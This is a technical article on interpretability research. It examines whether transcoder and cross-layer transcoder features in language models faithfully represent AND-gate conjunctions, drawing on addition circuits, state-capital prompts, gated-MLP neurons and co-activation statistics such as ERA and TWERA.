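If CLTs take the same shortcut in language models, their early layers should have unusually many active features. The researchers trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, using 100 million tokens. Both had 10,000 features per layer, with an average of about 12 to 15 active. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, which were also trained jointly, the numbers were similar across layers. Because the training was matched, this is good evidence that the imbalance comes from the CLT design and not from GPT-2.

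The researchers then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, including memorized passages and ordinary sentences from the internet. With the CLT, nearly all the positive contribution to the top output came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution grew roughly in proportion to depth. This comparison is weaker because the two kinds of transcoder came from different projects. Even a faithful CLT would also shift some contributions to early layers, since it is designed to represent a feature once and let it write to many layers.

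The choice can change an explanation considerably. For example, Gemma 2 completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software license with "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs, and together they bring the probability of "sell" close to 100%. The verb features fired at the expected positions on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented license.

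The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb features. Most of its important features connected directly to features for individual tokens, which suggests that the model memorized the passage. The steering results favor the per-layer account, at least on the existence of the verb features, but according to the study, the true circuit is unknown and the CLT could be right about this passage. Either way, a reader looking for jointly necessary inputs would find different candidates in the two graphs.

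### Whether the difference matters if the outputs agree

One reader of the study objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The reader suggested giving the toy network inputs other than +1 and −1 and checking whether the CLT's outputs diverge from the network's. Only such inputs could test this, because the CLT had already trained on every ordinary input.

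One of the researchers replied that the test would be useful but argued that faithfulness requires more. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same output for every new input, yet an explanation of one would be wrong for the other. The reader answered that the definition was fine but that incorrect predictions were still the only reason to care.

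Interventions can settle part of this disagreement because they test predictions that ordinary inputs don't. Suppose a and c are true, b and d are false, and a researcher sets e to zero before the second layer. In the network, i falls from 1 to 0, but in the CLT it stays at 1 because the lookup feature writes i without using e. The network and the CLT give the same outputs on all 16 inputs but respond differently when an intermediate result is removed, and someone looking for a conjunction wants to know that response. The study also recommends cutting the connection between layers to check whether a CLT has skipped a step.

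### A gate that exists only in the transcoder

Per-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a model's logic. Olah points out that each one replaces only one step of the model, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the model's. (A CLT loosens this limit, since a single feature can predict the result of several steps.) But even a transcoder that replaces one step could contain a gate that the model doesn't have.

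Olah's example is a model that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs:

y_k = ReLU(x_k) + ReLU(−x_k)

Each output depends on one input, so the model contains no conjunctions of different inputs. Transcoders trained on random sparse data learn this solution easily. Olah then makes one data point, p, appear repeatedly. It has a value of 1 for the first three inputs and 0 for the rest. When p makes up 5% of the data, the transcoder learns an extra feature with an activation of

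ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

where λ and b are positive numbers. The feature fires on p and writes p to the output.

This is a three-way AND gate. For example, if λ = 2 and b = 5, p gives an activation of 6 − 5 = 1, and removing any one of the three inputs lowers the pre-activation to −1. Each edge is 2 and the margin is 1, so the margin test would correctly identify all three inputs as necessary to the feature, even though they are not jointly necessary to anything in the model.

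Sparsity again explains the result, because the faithful solution needs three active features on p and the new feature replaces them with one. Such a feature appears only with both repetition and a sparsity penalty. Transcoder training text has many repeated passages, such as licenses and famous quotations, so a conjunction that fires only on a fixed phrase deserves extra suspicion, since the transcoder may have memorized the phrase even if the language model did not.

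Olah proposes comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the model's. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. On p, the model's Jacobian has nonzero entries only where an output depends on its own input. The transcoder's extra feature makes the first output also depend on the second and third inputs, which adds nonzero entries to its Jacobian. Penalizing the difference between the two Jacobians during training removed the false gate, though the remaining features were still slightly wrong.

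Olah describes the note as preliminary and gives reasons for caution about the penalty. A transcoder can add features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but let it match the Jacobian without learning the right mechanism. A perfect match may not be desirable anyway if the model's neurons each help represent several features, because the Jacobian then includes side effects of that sharing.

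### Many ANDs without dedicated neurons

A model can also compute a conjunction without a neuron dedicated to it. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* defines a layer as computing in superposition if it computes more features than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a layer can compute the AND of every pair of its inputs.

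The simple solution uses one neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), for each pair of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, this requires 499,500 neurons. In the shared solution, each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two inputs in its subset are active. One reads the AND of inputs 1 and 2 by averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

Suppose 100 neurons have both input 1 and input 2 in their subsets. If only those two inputs are active, all 100 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If only input 1 is active, they all output 0. If input 1 and an unrelated input 3 are active, only the neurons whose subsets also contain input 3 fire. If there are five of these, the average is 0.05 instead of 0. The method works when few inputs are active at once, because this interference then stays small.

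For a fixed accuracy, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, m. If the inputs are in superposition, meaning that they share dimensions of the incoming vector, the theorem of Hänni and colleagues gives a number of neurons that grows roughly as the square root of m (their abstract gives an exponent of two thirds). Both grow far more slowly than the simple solution, which needs a number of neurons proportional to m².

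These guarantees concern very large m. The width in the first proof is on the order of (log m)⁸ / ε², where ε is the permitted error. For 1,000 inputs, (log m)⁸ is already about 5 million with the natural logarithm, ten times as many neurons as the simple solution uses. Training might produce more efficient versions, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) derives lower bounds on the number of neurons needed to compute many ANDs in parallel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network that can compute every task in certain families needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

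In the shared solution, removing input 1 or input 2 eliminates the averaged output, so the conjunction is part of the network's computation. But each neuron has the much broader rule "any two of this subset" rather than "1 and 2". A transcoder has more units, so it could give the pair its own feature. That feature's AND would correctly describe what the layer computes, although its encoder and threshold would not belong to any neuron.

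Hänni and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide layers with random weights and no biases also allow a linear readout of every pairwise AND. A classifier trained to read "A and B" from a layer's neurons may therefore succeed even if the model never learned that conjunction. Transcoder features meet a stricter condition because they must help predict the MLP's output to the residual stream, but Olah's example shows that even this is not enough to conclude that the model uses the conjunction.

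### Gated MLPs and products

Many current models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, use gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes two linear functions of the input and multiplies one by a nonlinear function of the other. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) write the two linear functions as g = W_gate x and u = W_up x, and the neuron's activation as σ(g)u. The function σ is typically smooth, such as SiLU, which is close to g when g is large and positive and close to 0 when g is large and negative.

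A product behaves like an AND because it is zero if either factor is zero. A transcoder doesn't multiply the two readings, but it can approximate their product by adding them and applying a threshold. The table compares a SiLU neuron with a JumpReLU feature with input g + u and threshold θ = 5.

| g | u | Neuron's activation | Feature's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.6 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
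| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The neuron and the feature agree in the first three rows about whether both readings are necessary. They disagree in the last row because a strong enough g can replace u in a sum but not in a product. If parent A supplies g and parent B supplies u, doubling A's strength lets the transcoder feature activate without B, while the neuron still needs both. A researcher could test which description fits the model by looking for prompts with an unusually strong A and no B.

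Each parent may also contribute to both readings. If A and B each add 1.5 to g and 1.5 to u, the neuron's activation is 8.6 with both and about 1.8 with either one alone. Neither parent is strictly necessary, but their joint effect is well over twice the sum of their separate effects. A thresholded transcoder feature could make this gradual interaction look like a strict AND.

Shabalin and Piotrowski give a reason to expect transcoders to add the readings. A strongly active neuron responds mainly to one direction in its input, which is the sum of its gate and up vectors for positive activations and the up vector minus the gate vector for negative ones. They call these directions the neuron's effective encoders. A transcoder feature's encoder vector can copy an effective encoder, but the feature has to learn its own threshold.

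An attribution graph built from neurons doesn't show the conjunction either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a rule that gives each factor half the credit for a product, so the total still equals the neuron's activation. In the first row of the table, A and B would each get an edge of 4.3. Removing either one would eliminate the whole activation of 8.6, but two independent contributions of 4.3 would produce the same edges.

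### Transcoder features that follow single neurons

If a transcoder feature closely matches one neuron, its gate can be located in the model at that neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call such features neuron features. They compared features from 13 open-source transcoders with the neurons of the corresponding MLPs. They counted a match if the feature's encoder and decoder vectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron's effective encoder and output vector, respectively.

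Neuron features were a minority of the features in the transcoders but accounted for much of the activity in later layers. In the Gemma family, their share of the features in late layers rose from 5.9% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 37.1% for one with 27 billion, and their share of activations rose from 57.9% to 82.8%. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of layers for every transcoder except one, which had about 38%. In early layers, they made up no more than a third of the nodes.

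A neuron's activation also predicts when its matching feature fires. A classifier that used only this activation had a median AUC of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of neuron features for addition lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, so at least some of these features affect the model's behavior.

Features that didn't match a neuron had much less support from the model:

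- **Slopes.** In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same figure, and the remaining features gave about 0.05.
- **Repeat training.** In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a second transcoder trained from a different random start, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match, and 10,500 of those were neuron features.
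- **Initialization.** In a TopK transcoder, the encoder vectors of neuron features had turned almost completely away from their random starting directions. Those of other features kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs.

So a gate in a neuron feature is more likely to belong to the model than one in another feature, but its threshold may still come from the transcoder. In the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired only about a third as often as its neuron, and even the neuron's count depended on a cutoff that the researchers chose. If a neuron responds moderately to A alone and strongly to A and B together, a high threshold will make its feature an AND and a low one will make it an OR. A researcher can check this by removing each parent in the original model and recording the neuron's own activation. A drop to almost nothing would support the AND, while a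 moderate drop would mean that the transcoder's threshold had made a gradual response look like an AND.

A feature that matches no neuron isn't necessarily an artifact. Word pairs are a useful test because detecting one requires a conjunction of two tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that detect each of 1,500 word pairs. For 75.6% of the pairs, the text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained the pair. For neurons, this was true of almost none of the pairs. Yet a classifier using neurons could detect the pairs with an average AUC of 0.988. This result fits a model that computes many conjunctions with shared neurons, but a classifier can also do well by using related information. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model truly represents such features.

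They mostly tested per-layer transcoders, but they also examined two CLTs. The more a CLT feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled a neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 across models and layers. This fits the lookup table in the Boolean experiment, but it is weaker evidence than that experiment because a feature that several layers compute together might also resemble no single neuron.

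### Circuits made of neurons

Other work from 2026 traces circuits directly through neurons, without a dictionary. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated that preference. The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. The researchers also found small groups of neurons that represented the state in questions about a city's state capital, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

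Their method uses the neurons' activations before the MLP combines them into its output. Earlier comparisons had used the output's coordinates, which required circuits about 100 times as large. A conjunction found at a neuron in a circuit built from these activations is part of the model itself, because nobody trained the neuron to imitate something else. It is still uncertain whether that neuron is the right unit for describing the conjunction.

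Evidence from two Qwen models counts against the traditional objection that neurons respond to many unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits around neurons in another Qwen model and found that most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the rest. If this is typical, a gate at a neuron will often have a meaningful rule, instead of being one of many accidental pairs in a shared subset.

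Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied neurons' outputs and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. Its output has a single meaning, but two quite different contexts can activate it, so it may contain an OR between contexts, each of which could need several inputs. Finding that neurons have clear outputs therefore isn't enough to identify the logic of their inputs.

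Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a parent may be necessary to a neuron that the model as a whole doesn't need, which means a gate can be part of the model even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

Estimates of how few neurons matter also differ. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of their model, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the necessary share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A circuit for one narrow task can be much smaller,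 as the verb example shows. But in a large model, a neuron's inputs could be spread over so many parents that few are individually necessary, and a researcher would have to group them to see a conjunction.

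## Evidence across many prompts from addition features and co-activation

Testing whether a feature is an AND gate requires inputs that activate its parents separately as well as together. These are easy to produce for addition, because a researcher can list every problem of a given size and record when each feature fires. Ameisen and colleagues did this for two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features that fire only for particular pairs of digits. These features are the clearest observed case of transcoder features acting as AND gates.

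### Operand plots as truth tables

The 10,000 prompts have the form "calc: a+b=", where a and b each run from 0 to 99. Haiku answers all of them correctly. An operand plot shows one feature's activation at the "=" token for every prompt, with a on one axis and b on the other. A feature that responds to one operand produces stripes parallel to an axis, one that responds to the sum produces diagonal lines, and one that responds to the last digits of both operands produces a regular grid of points.

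An operand plot can serve as a truth table. Consider the inputs "a ends in 6" and "b ends in 9":

| a ends in 6 | b ends in 9 | Number of prompts | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100 | Fires | Fires |
| Yes | No | 900 | Silent | Fires |
| No | Yes | 900 | Silent | Fires |
| No | No | 8,100 | Silent | Silent |

The AND gate fires on 100 separate points, while the OR gate fires on 1,900 points that form crossing stripes. Both gates fire on 36+59, so an attribution graph for that prompt can't distinguish them. The 1,800 prompts with only one of the two inputs can, because only the OR gate fires on them.

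Ameisen and colleagues call operand plots complete descriptions of the features as functions on these 10,000 prompts. However, the plots vary the operands, not the parents, so a researcher also needs the parents' plots to check when each parent was active. And if an input is active on all 10,000 prompts, the plot can't show whether the target depends on it. For example, addition graphs contain features for "this is a math problem", which they describe as boring but necessary. A feature that looks like an AND of two digits could also require a mathematical context.

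*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, gives some evidence about context by showing where one of these features fires in ordinary documents. The feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, in either order. It also fires on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicts the publication year, 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature also fires in a table of astronomical measurements and in a column of costs that rises by a fixed amount.

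The conjunction therefore isn't specific to the "calc:" format. But these examples come from text where the feature was active, so they don't show how often it stays inactive when a 6 and a 9 appear with no reason to add them.

### The circuit for 36 + 59

The attribution graph for 36+59 has several parallel paths. On the path for the last digit, features for an operand ending in 6 and an operand ending in 9 both feed a feature labeled "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any earlier digits. Ameisen and colleagues call this a lookup table feature because it works like an entry in a memorized addition table. It feeds features for sums ending in 5, labeled "sum = _5".

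Another path uses approximate sizes. A lookup feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" feeds a feature for sums near 92. Both paths feed a feature for sums ending in 95, which promotes the answer.

That last feature may also be a conjunction. A sum near 92 could be 91 or 93, and a sum ending in 5 could be 85, but the two conditions together point to 95. Positive edges from both paths are compatible with an AND but don't establish one. The feature's operand plot could show whether it also fires on other sums near 92 or on other sums ending in 5.

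Ameisen and colleagues also examined the virtual weights among features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. Features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from lookup features such as "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". An addition problem has only one pair of last digits, so these two lookup features should not normally be active together. Each must therefore be enough to activate an "ends in 5" feature without the other, given whatever inputs are present on every addition prompt. The lookup features act as ANDs, and the "ends in 5" feature acts as an OR of those ANDs.

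### The parallelogram constraint

A single thresholded feature cannot detect a particular sum directly from separate information about the two operands. Ameisen and colleagues call the reason the parallelogram constraint. Suppose the operands a and b contribute separately to a feature's pre-activation:

h(a, b) = c + u(a) + v(b)

Here c is a constant, and u and v can be any functions of one operand. Then

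h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same terms: 2c + u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4). If the feature fires on 1+4 and 2+3, both pre-activations on the left exceed the threshold θ, so their sum exceeds 2θ. The right side has the same sum, so at least one of its pre-activations must exceed θ too. A feature that fires on 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also fire on 1+3 or 2+4, whose sums are not 5.

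For example, let each operand contribute its own value, with c = 0 and θ = 4.5:

| Problem | Pre-activation | Does the feature fire? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 4 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 + 3 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 + 3 | 4 | No |
| 2 + 4 | 6 | Yes |

Raising θ enough to turn the feature off on 2+4 would also turn it off on 1+4 and 2+3. Changing the contributions doesn't help either, because the equality holds for any u and v. The equality is exact only if c, the attention weights and the normalization denominators are the same on all four prompts, so it holds approximately in a real model.

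The same argument applies to last digits. If a feature fires on _6 + _9 and _7 + _8, it must also fire on _6 + _8 or _7 + _9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. A general "sum = _5" feature therefore needs an intermediate step. Even a lookup feature that fires on 6 and 9 in either order must also fire on _6 + _6 or _9 + _9 unless earlier features have already combined the operands.

According to a theorem by Elgot in threshold logic, as stated in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026), a single threshold unit can compute a logical function exactly when no group of inputs that should activate the unit has the same total as an equally large group that should not. The parallelogram constraint is the simplest case, where each group has two inputs. If an operand plot contains a rectangle with two opposite corners active and the other two silent, some earlier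 step must have combined the operands.

The constraint doesn't require that step to be a lookup table. Two earlier features could output ReLU(a + b − 4) and ReLU(a + b − 5). A later feature that adds the first and subtracts twice the second receives 1 when the sum is 5 and 0 or less for any other whole-number sum. With a threshold of 0.5, it detects "sum = 5" without any features for particular pairs of digits. The evidence that Haiku's transcoder uses lookup features comes from the operand plots and the graph, not from the constraint alone.

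### Addition in models with gated MLPs

Ameisen and colleagues attribute the constraint to both Haiku and its transcoder, describing Haiku's neurons and the transcoder's features as applying a nonlinearity to a sum. Gated neurons, which multiply two linear functions of their input, can avoid it. Suppose a neuron's gate is a + b − 4.5 and its other factor is 5.5 − (a + b). Both are 0.5 when the sum is 5, and they have opposite signs for any other whole-number sum. With the SiLU function on the gate, the neuron's activation is then positive only when the sum is 5, which a single transcoder feature cannot achieve.

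*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which has gated MLPs, to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The neurons form groups, and each group tracks the remainder when the sum is divided by a particular number, such as 2, 5 or 10. The remainder for 10 is the sum's last digit. The model uses the same neurons to find the month six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

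To find where the operands combine, Feucht and colleagues replaced the part of the internal vector that carries one operand with the same part from another prompt. When they did this before the layer 18 MLP, the answer changed as expected in over 95% of cases on the calendar and clock tasks. When they did it immediately after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower. A single MLP therefore does much of the combining. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features with operand plots similar to those of these neurons, but similar plots don't mean that the feature and the neuron combine their inputs in the same way.

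So a lookup feature in a transcoder for a gated model could exist because the transcoder needs an extra step that the model doesn't. The operand plots still correctly show when the transcoder's features fire, but this possibility is a reason to test whether the model uses the same intermediate result.

### A lookup feature mistaken for a sum feature

Before they had operand plots, Ameisen and colleagues labeled features from examples of text that activated them. They report making many mistakes, including labeling a "_6 + _9" feature as a "sum = _5" feature because of what came next in the examples.

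The mistake is understandable, because adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 always gives a sum ending in 5, so both labels fit every example on which the feature fires. Of the 10,000 prompts, 1,000 have a sum ending in 5, but only 200 of these come from such a pair. The other 800, such as 37+58, distinguish the two labels because they should activate a sum feature but not this lookup feature. Features are usually displayed as lists of texts that activate them, which leave out all 800.

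The researchers also had trouble telling whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in the data. These errors are unusually easy to catch in addition. For a feature about a legal or medical topic, nobody can list every input that should have activated it.

### Suppressing the operand features

Ameisen and colleagues tested the circuit by suppressing groups of features in Haiku and recording the effect on later features and on the answer. When they suppressed the "_6" features on the input, the "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and "sum = _95" features all weakened, while the features for approximate size were mostly unaffected. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as one would expect if the last digits were 9 and 9. Suppressing the "_9" features produced 91, although last digits of 6 and 6 would have given 92. They caution against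 drawing strong conclusions from the particular numbers.

Suppressing the features for approximate size had the opposite effect. It weakened the size path and the final sum features but did not affect the last-digit path. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" features themselves spread the model's answers over a range of about 5.

These results are good evidence that the two paths exist in Haiku and that the lookup features affect the answer, but much weaker evidence that the lookup feature is an AND gate. Any correct method of addition needs both last digits, so a wrong answer after suppressing either one doesn't identify the feature that combines them.

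The method of suppression is also a problem. Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the features' activations by −1, which removes twice a parent's edge from the target's pre-activation. In the two-parent example, this makes the AND and the OR respond identically:

| Parent A's activation | Pre-activation | AND (θ = 5) | OR (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 | Fires at 6 | Fires at 6 |
| Set to zero | 3 | Silent | Fires at 3 |
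| Multiplied by −1 | 0 | Silent | Silent |

With two equal edges and no constant input, reversing one parent always brings the pre-activation to 0. This turns off the target whatever its threshold, so the result can't show whether the target is an AND gate. Reversing a parent turns off the target when the parent's edge is at least half the margin, while ablating it does so only when the edge is at least the whole margin. Reversal therefore makes a parent whose edge is between these two values seem necessary when it is not.

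A practical reason for the stronger intervention is that Ameisen and colleagues found that setting features to zero often didn't change the model's output meaningfully. They suspect that their experiments capture the mechanisms only partly. If the chosen features carried half of the model's information about the 6, reversing them would remove about the full amount. But nobody knows the true fraction, so a particular result could come from removing the whole input or from pushing the target below the level that removal would produce.

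In the journal example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" features, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that later features use the lookup result even outside arithmetic. The experiment doesn't test what the lookup feature requires to fire, because the researchers set its activation directly.

### The Texas and "capital" inputs to "say Austin"

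Language tasks rarely have an equivalent of the 10,000 addition prompts. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both paths lead to "say Austin" features, which promote the answer. They summarize the last step as "Texas + capital → Austin", which looks like an AND.

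Their experiments support the two separate paths. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give completions that were not capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento".

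So both paths support "say Austin", and the model uses its representation of the state to choose a capital. But a target that simply added its inputs would also weaken when either input weakened, and these experiments again set features to negative multiples of their original values, so they don't show whether "say Austin" would be inactive if only one input were active at its normal level.

The changes in the answer don't require an AND feature that combines the two inputs either. Suppose the "Texas" path adds 2 to the logits of Austin and Houston, and the "capital" path adds 2 to those of Austin and Sacramento. Austin gets 4 and the others get 2, so the model answers "Austin". Without the "Texas" path, Sacramento ties with Austin, and without the "capital" path, Houston does, so either intervention could change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also found that a "shortcut" coexists with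 the two-step reasoning, so the answer doesn't depend entirely on one route.

Other prompts could supply some of the missing rows of the truth table. The Oakland prompt asks for a capital without mentioning Texas, and its graph has "say Sacramento" features in place of "say Austin". This is some evidence that asking for a capital isn't enough to activate "say Austin". But a summary graph can omit weakly active features, so a researcher should check the activation directly. Testing the Texas path alone would require a prompt that mentions Texas but doesn't ask for its capital.

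Birardi and Paulo used prompts of this kind with Gemma 2 2B. To group features, they recorded activations on sentences such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", which mentions Texas but doesn't ask for the capital. Another sentence describes a state's seat of government without naming a state. Checking the "say Austin" features on both sentences would test each input separately. A few sentences wouldn't give a complete truth table, though, because a "say Austin" feature might also fire on text about the wrestler Steve Austin, for reasons unrelated to Texas or capitals.

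Birardi and Paulo also swapped the features of one state for those of another in all 2,450 ordered pairs of different states, which redirected the answer to the intended capital in 72.8% of them. They tried changing the city, state and capital features in every combination, and most of the successful swaps worked best with only some of the three groups. These swaps don't settle whether the inputs are jointly necessary either, because the strengths that worked were concentrated around 2.4 and 6.9 times the features' original activations, where one input might cross an AND gate's threshold alone. In the two-parent example, multiplying A's edge of 3 by 2.4 gives 7.2, which exceeds the threshold of 5 without B.

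### ERA and TWERA

Another approach is to collect statistics from a large body of ordinary text. Virtual weights alone can mislead because many connect features that are never active together, a problem Ameisen and colleagues call interference. In a sample of connections checked on about 150 million tokens, interference affected a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights.

They therefore combine each virtual weight with data on co-activation. Let a_i be the activation of the source feature i, a_j the activation of the target feature j, and V_ij the virtual weight between them. The expected residual attribution, or ERA, is

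ERA = V_ij × E[a_i, counted only when a_j > 0]

where E is the average over all tokens and cases with a silent target count as zero. The target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more weight to cases in which the target is strongly active:

TWERA = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

Both cover only direct paths through the residual stream, not paths through attention heads. They are useful for finding likely parents. For example, Lindsey and colleagues used TWERA to trace the inputs of a general "harmful request" feature and found features for many specific kinds of harm.

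However, neither score can reveal a conjunction, because a token on which the target is silent adds nothing to either average. Those are the tokens that show whether one parent is enough. Suppose A and B each have an activation of 3 when active and a virtual weight of 1, and the target is the AND gate with θ = 5. Here are two samples of 1,000 tokens:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both active | 10 | 10 |
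| Only A active | 0 | 200 |
| Only B active | 0 | 200 |
| Neither active | 990 | 590 |
| ERA from A | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| TWERA from A | 3 | 3 |

The scores are identical in both samples, but only sample 2 has strong evidence of an AND gate, with 400 cases in which one parent was active and the target was inactive. Sample 1 has no such cases, so an OR gate would have fired on exactly the same tokens.

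If the target were the OR gate with θ = 2, sample 2 would give A an ERA of 0.63 and a TWERA of about 1.57. The TWERA is lower than 3 because the target often fires without A. The scores therefore reflect some differences between gates, but they mix how often a parent is active with how strongly it is active. An AND gate would produce the same TWERA if A always had an activation of 1.57 when the target fired.

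Both scores also miss inhibition. If a feature always prevents the target from firing, the two are never active together, so both scores are zero. C would therefore be missing from a rule such as "A and B, but not C". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles inhibition poorly. They also found high TWERA values for many extremely small virtual weights, so the co-activation data can largely determine which connections look important. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, conclude that this makes TWERA sensitive to the choice of dataset.

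WeightLens, one of two methods that Golimblevskaia and colleagues propose, uses unusually large weights to find tokens that might activate a feature, then runs the model and keeps only the tokens that do. They reason that a token characteristic of a feature should activate it without any context. This tests whether a single token is sufficient, but it discards tokens that activate the feature only in combination. A feature that fires on none of its candidate tokens alone would be worth checking for a conjunction.

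Their other method, CircuitLens, takes 100 examples on which a feature fired and groups them by which earlier features and attention heads contributed. If a feature's rule is an OR of several ANDs, the groups might correspond to the separate ANDs. But the method uses only examples on which the feature fired, so it can't show whether all of a group's contributors were needed.

### The frequencies that would reveal a conjunction

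To recognize an AND from ordinary text, one needs to know how often the target fires for each combination of its parents. In sample 2, the two gates would produce these frequencies:

| Condition | AND (θ = 5) | OR (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both active | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Only A active | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Only B active | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Neither active | 0 of 590 | 0 of 590 |

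These frequencies measure how often the target fired given the parents' activity, whereas ERA and TWERA measure how active a parent was in cases where the target fired.

The counts matter as well as the percentages. If the target never fires in 200 cases with only A active, its true firing rate in such cases is probably below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With only three such cases, the true rate could be more than half. Cases with both parents active may be scarce. If each parent were active on one token in 10,000, independently of the other, then in 150 million tokens each would be active about 15,000 times, but they would be active together only once or twice. Parents of the same feature are probably active together more often than that, but a researcher might still need to write prompts to get enough cases.

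A fair comparison also requires each parent feature to be about as active alone as it is alongside the other. If A is weaker when it appears alone, the target may be inactive for that reason and not because B is missing. Recording the target's pre-activation helps because it shows whether A alone brought the target close to its threshold. Other parent features can also differ between prompts with A alone and prompts with both, so frequencies from ordinary text are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

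Counting every possible pair of parents would be impractical for a transcoder with millions of features, but an attribution graph provides a short list of candidates. A researcher could choose a target, use the margin test to select two parents, and collect frequencies for only those three features.

### Contrasting prompts

Contrasting prompts differ in one relevant respect. Ameisen and colleagues expect them to be important in many circuit analyses, especially for finding features whose inactivity matters. For example, in the comparison of Michael Jordan with the invented Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features were active for Batkin but inactive or weaker for Jordan.

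Testing the effect of one input takes two prompts, but testing a conjunction of two inputs takes four. For the "_6 + _9" feature, suitable prompts would be 36+59, 36+58, 37+59 and 37+58. If the feature is an AND, only 36+59 should activate it. Each number changes by at most 1 across these prompts, so the features for approximate size should remain about as active.

Lindsey and colleagues describe how Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but will write one for either substance alone. The refusal behaves like an AND of the two substances, and a fourth prompt, asking for an advertisement for cleaning with water, would complete the truth table. To find the feature responsible, a researcher could look for the earliest feature that is active only on the prompt with both substances and has parents related to each. Later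 features may have the same pattern only because they receive input from that one.

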